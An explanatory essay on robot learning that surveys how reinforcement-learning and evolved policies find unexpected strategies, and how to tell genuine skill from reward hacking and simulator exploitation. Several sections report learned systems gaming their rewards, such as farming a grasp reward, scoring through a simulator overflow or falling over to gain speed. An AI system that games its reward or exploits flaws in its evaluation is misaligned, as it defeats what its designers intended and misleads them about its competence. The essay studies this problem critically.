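# Unexpected strategies in learned robots and how to tell skill from exploitation

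## How robots learn strategies that nobody wrote

In robot learning, a machine gets its behaviour from data or trial and error instead of from rules an engineer wrote. The behaviour is often not what the engineers intended. *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (Popov, Heess and colleagues, 2017) describes training a simulated arm to stack one Lego brick on another. Under one version of the scoring rule, the arm learned to flip the brick over instead.

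### Policies, episodes and rewards

Training produces a policy, a rule that maps what a robot senses to what it does next. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network, and training adjusts the network's parameters. In the Lego experiment, the network's inputs were the angles and speeds of the arm's six joints and three fingers, the position and orientation of both bricks, and the distance from each brick to the point where the fingertips would meet. Its output was nine numbers that set the velocities of the joints and fingers, updated every 50 milliseconds of simulated time.

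One attempt at the task is an episode. Popov and colleagues began each episode with the arm in a random position and cut it off after 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds. At every step a short program computed a number, the reward. In the simplest version the reward was one if the bricks were stacked and zero if they were not. Training then looks for the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^{t} r_t\right]$$

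Here $\pi$ is the policy, $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $T$ is the last step of the episode. The factor $\gamma$, which is at most one, makes later rewards count for a little less, and some teams leave it out. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over many episodes, since starting positions vary and chance affects what follows. By this formula, a policy that earns 100 points by stacking bricks is as good as one that earns 100 points in some other way.

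### Two ways to find a high-scoring policy

Reinforcement learning improves a single policy through repeated attempts. In the Lego experiment, the algorithm added random noise to the arm's movements so that it kept trying new things, and stored what happened. A second network learned from this record to estimate the reward that would follow any action in any situation. The algorithm then adjusted the policy's parameters so that it chose actions with higher estimates, and ran more episodes. The team got reliable stacking in under 10 million steps, which would take 16 real arms less than 10 hours.

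*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes how evolutionary search copies a population of candidates, changes the copies at random, and keeps the ones that do best on a fitness function. The fitness function has the same role as reward in reinforcement learning. For a legged robot, fitness might be the distance it covers before it falls. The search needs only each candidate's final score and does not have to work out which movement produced it.

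Both methods keep whatever scores well, whether or not it is what the designer intended. In an early example of evolutionary search from 1994, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks and measured their fitness as average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. He hoped they would develop limbs or a snake-like crawl. Instead, they became tall and rigid and gained speed by falling over. The search had worked correctly, but the measure rewarded falling as well as walking. To get walking, Sims had to change the measure by letting each creature settle before the timing started.

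Lehman and colleagues add that exploiting a loophole in the measure is often simpler than achieving the outcome the researcher wanted, which would help explain why such cases are common. Better search does not fix the problem and may make it worse. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) points out that a strong algorithm can find an intricate solution that a weaker one would miss, so a small mistake in the reward may do no harm for years and then cause problems as algorithms improve.

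### Sparse rewards and shaping

A sparse reward is given only when the robot completes the task. It is easy to write and hard to misinterpret, but if random movement never completes the task, every attempt scores zero and the algorithm has nothing to learn from. This happened with the Lego bricks. Under the sparse reward, the arm learned to grasp a brick and to stack one already in its gripper, but it never learned to pick up a brick from the table and stack it.

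The usual remedy is to reward progress as well, which researchers call shaping rewards. Popov and colleagues gave a reward of 0.125 when the fingers were close to the first brick, 0.25 when that brick was at least 3 centimetres above the table, and 1 when the bricks were stacked. With the grasping reward alone, the arm slowly learned to grasp. Adding the reaching reward made that faster, but the arm still learned only to grasp. It learned the full task only when the team added a reward that rose smoothly as the held brick neared the other one. In a test of 1,000 random starts, trained policies stacked the bricks 95.5 per cent of the time.

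A drawback of shaping is that it typically changes which policy is best. One of the team's arms grasped the brick but did not stack it, because the reward for grasping stopped before the reward for stacking began. At 0.25 points a step, an arm that holds the brick for most of an episode can collect up to 37.5 points, while an arm that lets go and misses loses the grasping reward for the remaining steps.

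A known way to avoid this is "potential-based" shaping. Krakovna and colleagues note that other kinds of shaping can change the best policy. In potential-based shaping, the designer gives every situation a number, its potential, and rewards the robot only for the change in that number from one step to the next. The robot earns nothing overall by moving forward and then back, or by standing still. A reward of 0.25 per step for holding a brick is not potential-based, because it keeps accumulating while nothing changes. But choosing a good potential requires some knowledge of how to do the task, which designers often lack when the task is complicated.

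### Why robots train in simulators

Ten million steps would put a lot of wear on a real arm, and most movements early in training are bad. A simulator removes the danger to the robot and the people around it, costs far less than hardware, and runs faster than real time. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026) describes modern simulators that run thousands of robots at once on graphics processors. *Isaac Lab* (2025), a paper on one such system, reports that the system's predecessor cut training times from days to hours. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025) gives an even shorter time in its title. A simulator also holds the exact position of every object, which makes rewards easy to compute. On a real table, as the Lego team pointed out, finding the bricks would require extra instruments.

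A simulator's physics engine calculates how things move. It advances time in small steps. At each step it adds up the forces on every body, updates speeds and positions, and checks which bodies are touching. Shorter steps follow real motion more closely but take more computation, so engineers choose a length that is accurate enough for ordinary movement. Most engines for robotics also treat bodies as perfectly rigid, although real robot limbs bend and vibrate under load.

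Contact is harder to simulate. A real surface pushes back only when something touches it, and friction resists sliding in any direction, up to a limit that depends on how hard the surfaces press together. On a diagram, the possible forces form a cone. Calculating the exact forces at many contacts at once is slow and sometimes unstable, and *CLASH* (2026), a paper on simulated collisions, describes two common shortcuts. Engineers can replace the cone with a flat-sided one, which simplifies the equations but may leave friction pointing in slightly the wrong direction. Or they can treat the contact as a stiff spring, which lets bodies sink into each other a little. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey, reports that in MuJoCo, the engine behind the Lego experiment, a sliding contact can also carry force across a small gap.

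Simulators also model motors poorly. In most of them, a motor instantly delivers exactly the commanded force, whereas real motors lag, have some play in their gears, and weaken as the battery drains. Few simulators model batteries at all.

Aljalbout and colleagues call the difference between the simulated and the real environment the reality gap; other writers say "sim-to-real gap". They keep it apart from the performance gap, which belongs to one particular policy:

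$$G_{\text{perf}}(\pi) = \left|J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi)\right|$$

Whether a policy works on a real robot depends partly on which parts of the simulator it relies on. A policy trained in a crude simulator may still work if it doesn't depend on the parts that are wrong. But even a fairly accurate simulator can produce a useless policy if the policy's success depends on a single error. This is more likely than it sounds, because although a simulator's errors may be small and rare under ordinary movement, a training run that tries millions of movements will find errors that increase its reward and learn to exploit them repeatedly.

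How much this hurts depends on the task. In *robot startups are trying everything* (September 2026), the newsletter Understanding AI reported that practically every company making a humanoid robot now teaches it to walk by reinforcement learning in simulation. Developers train the robot on thousands of versions of the simulated terrain, so it gains little by relying on a quirk of any one version. Skills for handling objects transfer less well from simulation to real robots. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI trained a model on 5,704 hours of simulated handling across 94,200 varied environments, and on a real robot it could put an apple on a plate. They used only rigid and jointed objects, and left insertion, cloth, rope and liquids as open problems.

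### Learning from demonstrations

Trial and error also works better when the robot starts with human demonstrations. *Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations* (2017) tried to teach a simulated hand several tasks, including hammering a nail. A sparse reward mostly failed. According to Understanding AI, shaped rewards taught the hand to hammer in about 50 hours of training, but with an awkward grip that would probably not work in reality. With 25 human demonstrations, the hand learned a better technique in about six hours.

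A robot can also learn without any reward. In behavioural cloning, a person steers the robot through the task many times, and the network learns to reproduce the person's actions by minimising the difference between the actions it predicts and the ones the person took. Cadene, Aliberts and colleagues (2026) note in *LeRobot* that nobody has to design a reward and that the robot does less risky exploring. A policy trained this way still makes mistakes, but training has not pushed it to look for ways to score points without doing the task.

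Vision-language-action models apply the same idea on a large scale. They turn a camera image and an instruction in ordinary language into movements. *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) traces the term to RT-2, which Google announced in 2023. Google took a model that already handled text and images and trained it to output a string of eight numbers, most of which gave the position and angle of the gripper and how far to open it. After the robot moved a few inches, it took a new picture and the model output another string. People produced the training data by steering 13 robots through more than 130,000 attempts at kitchen tasks over 17 months.

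According to *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), however, an imitating policy is at best as good as its demonstrations, and its small errors compound. *EXPO-FT* (Dong, Hung and colleagues, 2026) found that pretrained vision-language-action models consistently fall short of the reliability that real use requires. Developers therefore increasingly tune these models with reinforcement learning after training them on demonstrations, which reintroduces a reward.

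Amin and colleagues at the company Physical Intelligence used such a reward to train robots. They first trained a model on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, then had it fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso on real robots, while people marked each attempt as a success or a failure. Each attempt lost one point for every step before the last, plus a large fixed penalty if it failed. A second network learned to predict the remaining score from any moment, and the team used its predictions to label each action as better or worse than a threshold. They then trained the policy on all the data with those labels attached, and at run time gave it the "better" label as input so that it would produce that kind of action. On some of the hardest tasks, this more than doubled the number of successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate.

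That tuning used no physics engine, so the robot had no simulated physics to exploit. It could still learn surprising strategies, because the reward favours speed and a shortcut counts as a success if the person marking the attempt accepts it. In one shirt-folding test, the team counted a fold as a success only if the collar faced up, which the robot could not have inferred from a looser rule.

### Where an unexpected strategy can come from

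One reason a learned strategy can be unexpected is that engineers imagine only a few ways to do a task, while the training search covers far more. A policy may do exactly what they wanted in a way none of them had thought of.

The reward is another source of unexpected strategies. Popov and colleagues gave a reward for grasping whenever the brick was 3 centimetres up, because they reasoned that this "is only possible if the arm is holding the brick". Most rewards rely on a similar inference from something easy to measure to something people want, and a policy can satisfy the measurement even when the inference is wrong.

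The simulator is the remaining source of unexpected strategies. A movement can meet the reward's terms as written and still depend on friction or contact forces that no real surface would supply. For this reason, Krakovna and colleagues count the training environment as part of the task's specification. An engineer who picks a physics engine also makes assumptions about the task, and in their view these are mostly details that "simply never occurred to the designer".

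## What it means for a strategy to be unexpected

Lehman and colleagues define surprise as observing an outcome that differs significantly from expectations based on intuition, past experience or a theory. Whether a strategy is unexpected therefore depends on the observer. A way of walking may surprise the engineer who trained the robot but not a colleague who had already seen it in another laboratory.

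A program can surprise the person who wrote it, even though its instructions are unambiguous and its author has read all of them. A well-known result in theoretical computer science shows that for many programs, nobody can know the outcome without running them. Langton's ant is a small example of how hard prediction can be. A simulated ant moves across a grid of black and white cells. If it lands on a black cell, it paints the cell white and turns left. If it lands on a white cell, it paints the cell black and turns right. Over tens of thousands of moves, the ant builds a "highway", a repeating pattern of fixed width that extends indefinitely, which few people would guess from the two rules.

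A robot's designers know even less in advance, since a trained neural network gives them no readable rules to study.

### A test for emergence

Researchers often say that a pattern like the ant's highway "emerges" from simple rules. In *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life* (1999), Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère complained that their colleagues used the word too freely, sometimes in place of an explanation. They proposed a test with three conditions: design, observation and surprise. A designer must have built the system by describing local interactions, such as single moves of the ant. An observer who fully understands that design must describe the system's overall behaviour in different terms, such as highways. And the causal link between the local interactions and the overall behaviour must not be obvious to that observer.

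By this test, a behaviour can stop being emergent. Simulated birds that follow three steering rules will part around an obstacle and rejoin, which was clearly emergent when it was first reported in 1987. By 1999, the technique was so common in computer graphics that Ronald and colleagues thought the behaviour might no longer count as emergent. They also said that wall following was not emergent in a robot with one routine for avoiding obstacles and another for seeking walls. The roboticist Luc Steels had called it emergent because neither routine specified a constant distance from the wall. Ronald and colleagues replied that anyone who knew the two routines could work out what the robot would do.

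The emergence test and Lehman's definition can give different answers. Karl Sims did not expect his virtual creatures to score well by falling over, but it is easy to see why they did. Ronald and colleagues emphasize how quickly surprise fades once an observer thinks about the design, and in this case it fades almost immediately.

A robot can also be surprising when it does what its engineer hoped. *Surprise versus unsurprise* (Ronald and Sipper, 2001) describes a hypothetical engineer who evolves a robot to clear litter from office floors. In tests it removes 72 per cent of the litter, and the customer is delighted, but the engineer cannot fully explain how its sensors and motors produce the result. Ronald and Sipper call this "unsurprising surprise". They recommend a stringent review of testing before a company sells any product of this kind, because the engineer has no theory to predict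 where it will stop working.

They apply the emergence label to evolved robots in general and to neural networks that classify patterns. On that reading, most learned policies would qualify, including those that do the task exactly as the designers expected. The test is a good reason to be careful with learned robots as a class, but Lehman's definition is better for identifying a particular odd strategy.

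### Unforeseen, undemonstrated or improbable

People call a robot's strategy new or unexpected for different reasons. Its designers may not have foreseen it, it may be absent from the demonstrations the policy learned from, or the policy may have been very unlikely to produce it before the latest round of training. These conditions often occur together, but a strategy can meet one without meeting the others.

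Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved controllers for small two-wheeled robots that had to drive towards a light. They wanted to see whether evolution would find the textbook solution, in which each light sensor drives the opposite wheel and the robot steers smoothly towards the light. Many of the robots spun their way there instead. According to Lehman and colleagues, a very large share of the possible controllers produce spinning, while only a tiny share produce the textbook solution, which needs a delicate balance. Spinning was therefore the more likely result, even though the researchers did not foresee it.

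*Guided Discovery of New Behaviors using Diffusion Policies* (Yu, Sanokowski and Khadiv, 2026) includes a test task that shows the opposite combination. An agent earns the same reward for turning 45 degrees left or right, but every demonstration turns right. A policy trained on those demonstrations almost never turns left. The left turn is undemonstrated and improbable, yet the researchers already knew about it because they had chosen a task with two equally good answers.

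*SimpleVLA-RL* (2025) describes training a vision-language-action model to move a can next to a pot in simulation. All the demonstrations grasped the can, but after reinforcement learning the model pushed it, which the team had not anticipated. The reported success rates do not show how likely pushing was beforehand, because they count any attempt that gets the can to the right place. During training, the team sampled the model's actions at random, with a setting that made unlikely actions more common, but during evaluation the model always took its most probable action. A strategy could therefore appear in training and never appear in a test of the same model.

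To estimate how improbable a success is, researchers can run a policy many times from the same starting position. Sun, Simchowitz and Song (2026), in *Beyond Validation Loss*, use a measure called pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds:

$$P_k = \mathbb{E}_{c}\left[1-\left(1-q(c)\right)^k\right]$$

Here $q(c)$ is the chance that a single attempt succeeds from starting position $c$, and $\mathbb{E}_c$ averages over starting positions. A policy that succeeds 2 per cent of the time from some position has about a 48 per cent chance of at least one success in 32 attempts, but if it never succeeds from that position, the chance stays at zero however many attempts it makes.

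Sun and colleagues found that during training on demonstrations, a policy's average success rate can rise while its pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, falls. Suppose a policy succeeds 50 per cent of the time from an easy position and 20 per cent of the time from a hard one. Its average is 35 per cent, and in 32 attempts it will almost certainly succeed at least once from either position. If more training raises the success rate to 90 per cent from the easy position and lowers it to zero from the hard one, the average rises to 45 per cent but pass@32 falls to about 50 per cent. Whether a strategy counts as improbable therefore depends on when in training somebody measures it.

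Pass@k counts successes of every kind, so it cannot identify a rare way of succeeding. Yu and colleagues measure rarity more directly. They take a short sequence of actions, calculate its distance from the nearest samples that the original policy produces in the same situation, and rank that distance against the policy's ordinary output. They looked for sequences between the 90th and 98.5th percentiles, which are unusual but not extreme. Ordinary sampling produced these about 5 per cent of the time, compared with 59 per cent for their guided method. Because a rare movement may simply be a bad one, the team had a second program correct the movements and added to the training data only those that then completed the task in simulation.

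Researchers disagree about how far reinforcement learning can take a policy beyond what it already does. In *SimpleVLA-RL*, which used a sparse reward, a model given no demonstrations of five tasks scored zero on all of them both before and after reinforcement learning. With 100 demonstrations per task, reinforcement learning raised the average score from 7.3 to 25.4 per cent. Yu and colleagues think reinforcement learning usually refines a pretrained policy's existing behaviour unless designers shape the reward towards new goals. *Behavioral Mode Discovery for Fine-tuning Multimodal Generative Policies* (Longhini, Emukpere and colleagues, 2026) reports that reinforcement learning often reduces several ways of doing a task to one.

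Researchers disagree about a similar question in language models. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found that base models could already produce the reasoning seen after reinforcement learning. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) disputes this. For robots, a strategy's low probability before training is weak evidence that training created it. Training may instead have made a rare behavior common, which could surprise the designers just as much.

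### Why an exploit can be creative

Lehman and colleagues call many of these results creative, using the term in a defined sense. The standard definition in psychology requires an idea to be both original and effective, and Kim and Runco describe this definition as widely accepted in *Quantifying the Standard Definition of Creativity*.

Colin (2017), in *Analyzing Ambiguity in the Standard Definition of Creativity*, points out that "original" and "effective" are incomplete terms, because an idea is original relative to some group or history and effective relative to some goal or standard. The definition also leaves open who does the judging. One of his examples is Betty, a New Caledonian crow that built a tool to get food. The tool worked, and she had never made one like it or seen another crow do so, so she was creative relative to her own history and goal. By contrast, people judge Van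 Gogh's creativity against the history of art and the standards of today's experts.

A trained robot's strategy can be judged effective by its score or by what the designers wanted. In 1997, Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier. It got a perfect score by producing a force so large that the number overflowed and the simulator sometimes recorded zero. The strategy was original and, judged by its score, as effective as possible, but it was useless for stopping a plane without hurting the pilot. Some researchers require a creative strategy to be surprising as well as original and effective, but Feldt's result would meet that requirement too. Calling a strategy creative therefore does not establish whether it is a skill or an exploit unless the speaker also says how they are judging effectiveness.

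### What a collection of anecdotes can show

Lehman and colleagues made their collection by sending a call to mailing lists for researchers in digital evolution. They received 90 submissions and chose 32 anecdotes, which they sorted into four rough groups.

In cases of "misspecified fitness functions", such as Sims's falling creatures, the measure did not capture what the experimenter wanted. AI safety researchers call this reward hacking, which means scoring well on the reward without achieving the intended outcome. In cases of "unintended debugging", the search found and used an unknown bug in software or hardware. If the bug is in the simulated physics, the result is simulator exploitation, a high score that relies on effects no real robot would encounter. "Exceeding experimenter expectations" covers legitimate solutions that nobody had considered or that people had thought impossible.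 Such a solution is surprising competence if it also works in the real world. "Convergence with biology" covers results that resemble something in nature, such as a soft simulated creature that crawled like an inchworm. The resemblance interests biologists but does not show that the creature would work outside the computer.

Some cases fit poorly in the categories Lehman and colleagues give them. After researchers disabled a robot's gripper, the arm learned to force its fingers open around a box by striking it. Lehman and colleagues list this under unintended debugging, although the arm did get hold of the box. They list an evolved electronic circuit among the valid solutions, although it worked only at the laboratory's temperature and relied on quirks of one chip. An engineer who needed a thousand such circuits would probably have classified it differently.

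The collection is good evidence that surprises happen, in many kinds of system and to experienced people. It cannot show how often they happen, because nobody counted the experiments that went as planned. A story got in only if a researcher noticed the behaviour, remembered it, thought it worth sending, and persuaded the editors, who describe the result as a "greatest hits" collection. Funny and dramatic cases had an advantage. A policy that gained a few per cent from a small error in simulated friction would make a dull story, and might not be noticed at all.

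Lehman and colleagues note that researchers usually publish their final, successful experiments as if they were the only ones, so the published record probably contains too few surprises. In their informed judgement, which is not based on a count, misspecified measures are the most common source of surprises. They suggest surveying researchers about how often they are surprised, though the results would still depend on what people remember and choose to report.

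Readers of such stories also have to allow for hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an event was once it has happened. Those who read that a speed measure led to creatures that fell over may easily think Sims should have predicted it. Lehman and colleagues ask readers to give the experimenters some leeway, and argue that experimenters are well placed to report their own surprise. That is reasonable, but memory can make an event seem more or less surprising than it was, and some of these events were decades old when the paper appeared.

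Ronald and colleagues suggest that researchers who define emergence as a departure from an observer's model should record their expectations beforehand. A robotics team could do the same by listing, before training starts, the ways it thinks a policy might do the task or cheat. The team could then compare the result with the list instead of relying on memory.

### What to do with a surprise

Feldt became suspicious of his aircraft brake results because the search produced nearly perfect solutions almost immediately, when he had expected it to take many generations. He found no fault in the evolutionary algorithm, then checked the simulator and discovered the overflow.

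Babak Hodjat was similarly suspicious of a program evolved to forward one chosen signal out of several. It seemed to have too few rules to do the job, so his team expected to find a bug in the scoring. They tested the program on every possible case, and it was right every time. It needed fewer rules because it relied on the order in which the system evaluated them.

Both results looked too good to be true, but one was genuine. Surprise was a good reason to investigate both, but it didn't help predict what the investigations would find.

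A lack of surprise is not a reliable guide either. Marc Schoenauer and his colleagues used evolution to infer underground rock layers from the echoes of controlled explosions, and were delighted when it produced layouts with very high scores. An expert in seismic data then saw that the layouts were chaotic piles of rock that nobody with experience in the field would have accepted.

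## Unexpected strategies that show real skill

Surprising competence has to work in the real world, but for several of the best-known examples the evidence comes only from simulation.

### Walking without feet

In *Robots that can adapt like animals*, Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014) wanted a six-legged robot to keep walking after losing a leg or a motor. Engineers cannot plan for every way a robot might break, so the team gave it a large collection of gaits to try.

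The researchers built the collection of gaits in simulation with an evolutionary algorithm called MAP-Elites. Most evolutionary searches look for one best candidate, but MAP-Elites keeps the best candidate of each type, and the researchers choose how to define the types. They sorted gaits by the share of time each foot touched the ground, from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of 25. Six feet with five levels each give $5^6$, or 15,625, types.

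Each gait was a list of 36 numbers that set the size and timing of the leg movements. The algorithm picked a stored gait, changed it at random, simulated it for five seconds, and measured how far the robot moved in a set direction. It kept the new gait if no stored gait of the same type went as far. After 40 million simulated trials, which took about two weeks on one computer, the collection held about 13,000 gaits.

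The team thought it would be impossible to find a gait in which no foot ever touches the ground. According to Lehman and colleagues, the search found one in which the simulated robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows with its feet in the air. The program skipped the first few tenths of a second so that it would describe the steady gait and not the starting position, which gave the robot time to turn over.

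This was a legitimate solution. The team wanted varied gaits, including some that make little use of a damaged part, and an elbow can push against the ground much as a foot can. But the published description is of a simulated robot, and the physical tests were poorly suited to checking this gait. The real robot measured its speed with a camera on top of its body. When it flipped over, the readings could be wrong by several metres, so the team recorded any distance below zero or above two metres as zero. A real robot that walked on its elbows might therefore have scored as if it had stayed still.

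The physical tests show that the collection held many usable gaits. The robot tried the gait with the highest predicted speed, measured the result, and revised its predictions for similar gaits. It stopped when it found a gait at least 90 per cent as fast as the best prediction. The team ran this procedure 240 times. With one leg missing, the robot reached a median speed of 0.21 metres per second, compared with 0.04 for a standard hand-designed gait. With two legs missing, the speeds were 0.17 and 0.05. Across four kinds of damage, the robot typically needed eight trials and just over a minute. Even undamaged, it walked at 0.32 metres per second, compared with 0.24 for the standard gait, although Cully and colleagues meant that gait as a reference point, not a strong competitor.

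### Pushing instead of grasping

The model in *SimpleVLA-RL* learned to push a can next to a pot, although its demonstrations showed only grasping. It also learned to push in tasks where the instruction was to place one object to the left or right of another. The team calls this "pushcut", short for "push-driven shortcut".

The sparse reward helps explain this. The algorithm gave equal credit to every action in a successful attempt and no separate reward for grasping the can. Pushing the can into the right place earned as much reward as carefully grasping it, without the risk of a bad grip or a clumsy release.

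After 1,000 demonstrations per task, reinforcement learning raised success from 28.1 to 61.2 per cent on the can task, from 37.5 to 45.3 per cent on placing to the left, and from 28.7 to 37.5 per cent on placing to the right. With only 100 demonstrations, it raised success on the can task from 9.4 to 51.6 per cent. These figures include both pushes and grasps.

The team also tested its method on physical arms, where reinforcement learning in simulation raised the average success rate across four tasks from 17.5 to 38.5 per cent. The team had not reported pushing in any of those four tasks. The simulated training scenes varied in clutter, lighting, background, table height and the wording of instructions, but whether a push works depends heavily on friction. A tall can that slides on one table may tip over on another. Pushing is therefore a plausible skill that still needs a physical test.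 Whether it satisfies an instruction to "place" something is a separate question.

### Assembly with a reward for the result

In *AlphaNIST*, Zhang, Akinola and colleagues (2026) applied the same kind of reward to a much harder problem. They trained a simulated arm on a standard board of 20 assembly tasks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The arm has to fit pegs and rods into holes, put gears on shafts, thread nuts onto bolts, and plug in electrical connectors. Some parts are only 4 millimetres across, and some fit with no clearance.

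The arm has seven joints and a two-fingered gripper. Its policy receives the state of the robot and a set of points on the surfaces of the robot, the part and the place where the part belongs. It does not receive a label for the task. The reward at each step is

$$r_t = r_t^{\text{succ}} - c\left(\lVert a_t\rVert^2 + \lVert \dot q_t\rVert^2 + \lVert \tau_t\rVert^2\right)$$

Here $r_t^{\text{succ}}$ is one when the part comes within 1 millimetre of its final pose and zero before that. The robot earns this point once, and the attempt ends. The other terms are small penalties for large commands $a_t$, fast joint movement $\dot q_t$ and high joint torque (turning force) $\tau_t$. They discourage violent motion but give no information about how to assemble anything.

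A sparse reward like this failed in the Lego experiment because the arm never completed the full task by chance. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by changing where attempts begin, using a method from OmniReset, a system that Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026) describe in *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*. Before training, a program stores starting positions in which the part lies loose on the table, sits in the gripper, hovers near its destination, or is already partly in place. A peg that starts halfway into its hole needs only a push, so even a poor policy sometimes gets the reward. Once the policy can finish from there, it also has a chance of succeeding from positions slightly earlier in the task.

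The program also adjusts how often it uses each starting position. If the policy has recently succeeded from position $i$ in a fraction $\hat p_i$ of attempts, the chance of choosing that position is

$$q_i \propto \varepsilon + \sqrt{\hat p_i\,(1-\hat p_i)}$$

The square root is largest, at 0.5, when the policy succeeds half the time. It falls to about 0.14 when the policy succeeds 2 per cent of the time, and to zero when it always fails or always succeeds. Most practice therefore goes to positions the policy can solve sometimes but not reliably. The small constant $\varepsilon$ keeps every position in use.

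The team compared one policy for all 20 tasks with 20 separate policies. They also compared the sparse reward with a version that added shaping rewards for having the gripper near the part and the part correctly aligned.

| Training success | Sparse reward | With shaping rewards |
|---|---|---|
| One shared policy | 98.2% | 17.8% |
| Twenty separate policies, average | 81.4% | 78.3% |

These rates cover all the starting positions, including the easy ones where the part is almost in place. The separate policies almost never completed some tasks from random starts, such as inserting a 4-millimetre peg, because the parts were so hard to pick up. The shared policy learned these tasks too. The shared policy took 410 hours of processor time, compared with about 16,100 for the 20 separate policies.

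The 17.8 per cent figure may have more than one cause. Zhang and colleagues suggest that shaping favours different half-finished solutions for different shapes, which would interfere with learning a shared policy. The size of the shaping rewards may also matter. The policy acts 25 times a second, so a 15-second attempt has 375 steps. Each shaping term has a weight of 0.01. If a term can reach its full value at every step, it adds up to 3.75 points over the attempt, while finishing earns one point and ends all further reward. The same incentive kept the Lego arm holding its brick, but it cannot be the whole explanation here, because separate policies did fairly well with the same reward. More computation also helped. With 256,000 parallel simulations, the shared policy reached 77.4 per cent with shaping and 97.4 per cent without.

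### Regrasping, tapping and coming back later

Zhang and colleagues did not specify a method for their policy to follow, so its methods were unexpected in the weaker sense that nobody had demonstrated or rewarded them. In one of the clearest examples, the gripper picks up an 8-millimetre peg near the middle, which leaves too little of the peg free to go all the way into the hole. It then drops the peg on the board and picks it up again near one end.

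The policy handles other parts differently. It threads a small nut onto a bolt by repeatedly tapping one side of the nut, turning it a little further each time. It rolls a larger nut from its edge onto a flat face before placing it, and turns a waterproof connector around by pressing it against the board.

The team also trained policies to assemble several parts in one attempt, in any order. The policies received the success reward only when all the parts were in place at the same time. The success rate fell gradually from 99 per cent with one part to 84 per cent with ten. If each of the ten parts succeeded independently, an overall rate of 84 per cent would require about 98.3 per cent for each part, so the longer task seems to have added little difficulty beyond more chances to fail.

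In one ten-part run, the arm moved a USB connector closer from a far corner, assembled a rod, and then came back to plug the connector in. In another, it threaded a nut with unusually small turns, which kept the gripper clear of a neighbouring connector. Zhang and colleagues reasonably call this "planning-like", though a policy might produce the same sequence by reacting to each new arrangement of parts, without planning ahead. The published examples also come from selected runs, so they do not show how often the policy returns to an unfinished part.

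### What the limits and the reward leave out

The team ended any attempt in which a joint exceeded the real arm's limits, to keep the policy from relying on speed or force that real motors cannot supply. The limits are 2.175 radians (about 125 degrees) per second and 87 newton metres of torque for the four joints nearest the base, and 2.61 radians per second and 12 newton metres for the other three. A robot that breaks a limit usually loses its chance of the point, so training favours strategies that stay within the limits.

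These limits apply to the motors, not to the contacts between objects, so a policy can still rely on faulty simulated friction. They also protect the arm better than they protect the parts. Taken alone, a torque of 87 newton metres would let the robot push with about 174 newtons at half a metre from the joint. That is roughly the weight of 18 kilograms, and probably more than a small connector can take.

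The reward leaves a different gap, because it depends only on the first moment the part is close enough. A peg deep in a tight hole will probably stay there, but a connector could spring back when the gripper lets go, and a nut within a millimetre of its final position could still be loose. A bent pin would not reduce the reward if the part reached the right place. The ten-part task closes some of this gap, since the earlier parts have to stay in place until the last one arrives, but the last part does not have to stay in place afterward.

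All the results in *AlphaNIST* come from simulation. The team says that matching the arm's speed and torque limits does not show that the policy would work despite sensing errors, delays or inaccurate contact physics. They plan to test it on a physical board.

### What worked on real robots

Some unexpected strategies have already worked well on physical robots. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved robots that spun their way towards a light. Lehman and colleagues report that spinning was more robust than the textbook method. It kept working at high motor speeds, where the textbook method could not correct its course quickly enough. It also coped better with small differences between individual robots and was less likely to leave them stuck in corners.

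Handling objects is a harder test. Yin and colleagues trained OmniReset policies in simulation to insert a peg, screw a leg into a table, and slide a drawer into a cabinet, then ran them on a physical arm. At each step, the reward gave up to one point for having the object in its goal position, and up to 0.1 each for having the gripper near the object and the object near the goal. It also penalized jerky movement. The weights were the same for every task, and none of the terms specified how to do it.

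In simulation, the table-leg policy picked up the leg, pushed it against the table to get a better grip, and twisted it into the hole. More oddly, the drawer policy flipped the drawer over repeatedly and then pushed it into the cabinet, without ever grasping the drawer firmly.

Because these policies relied on exact object positions from the simulator, the team recorded 80,000 simulated runs and trained a second policy to imitate them using images from three cameras. The second policy controlled the real arm.

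| Task | Simulation, exact positions | Simulation, cameras | Real arm | Real arm, first try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peg | 95.0% | 55.5% | 35 of 41 (85%) | 9 of 41 |
| Table leg | 93.9% | 43.7% | 31 of 55 (56%) | 24 of 55 |
| Drawer | 89.6% | 84.0% | 8 of 52 (15%) | 3 of 52 |

The team counted an attempt on the real arm as a failure only if a person had to step in, so the robot could drop a part and try again. That may be why the peg results look better there than in simulation. If the arm froze for two seconds, a separate program opened the gripper to free it. The team also put a soft mat on the table, which made flipping easier, and excluded runs in which the robot tore a fixed part loose. The tasks were still hard, since a policy trained on 100 real demonstrations succeeded only once on each.

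The table leg result is the best evidence here of unexpected skill in handling objects. The robot completed a long task on real hardware more than half the time, usually on the first try, and nobody had told it to use the table to improve its grip. The drawer result is much weaker evidence. The team had measured the friction and delay in the real arm's joints and cut the typical error in simulated joint angles from about 7 degrees to under 2. That was accurate enough for the peg, but Yin and colleagues found that even small remaining errors could ruin the flip. If the eight successful runs used the flip, flipping a drawer is physically possible but too delicate to rely on.

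Other learned methods transferred badly too. Some policies turned the peg by pushing it against the back of the hole, which often failed because real contact differed slightly from simulated contact. Others dropped the peg above the hole and caught it again, which required exact timing. These problems are a reason for caution about the regrasping in *AlphaNIST*, although letting the peg land on the board first probably leaves more room for error.

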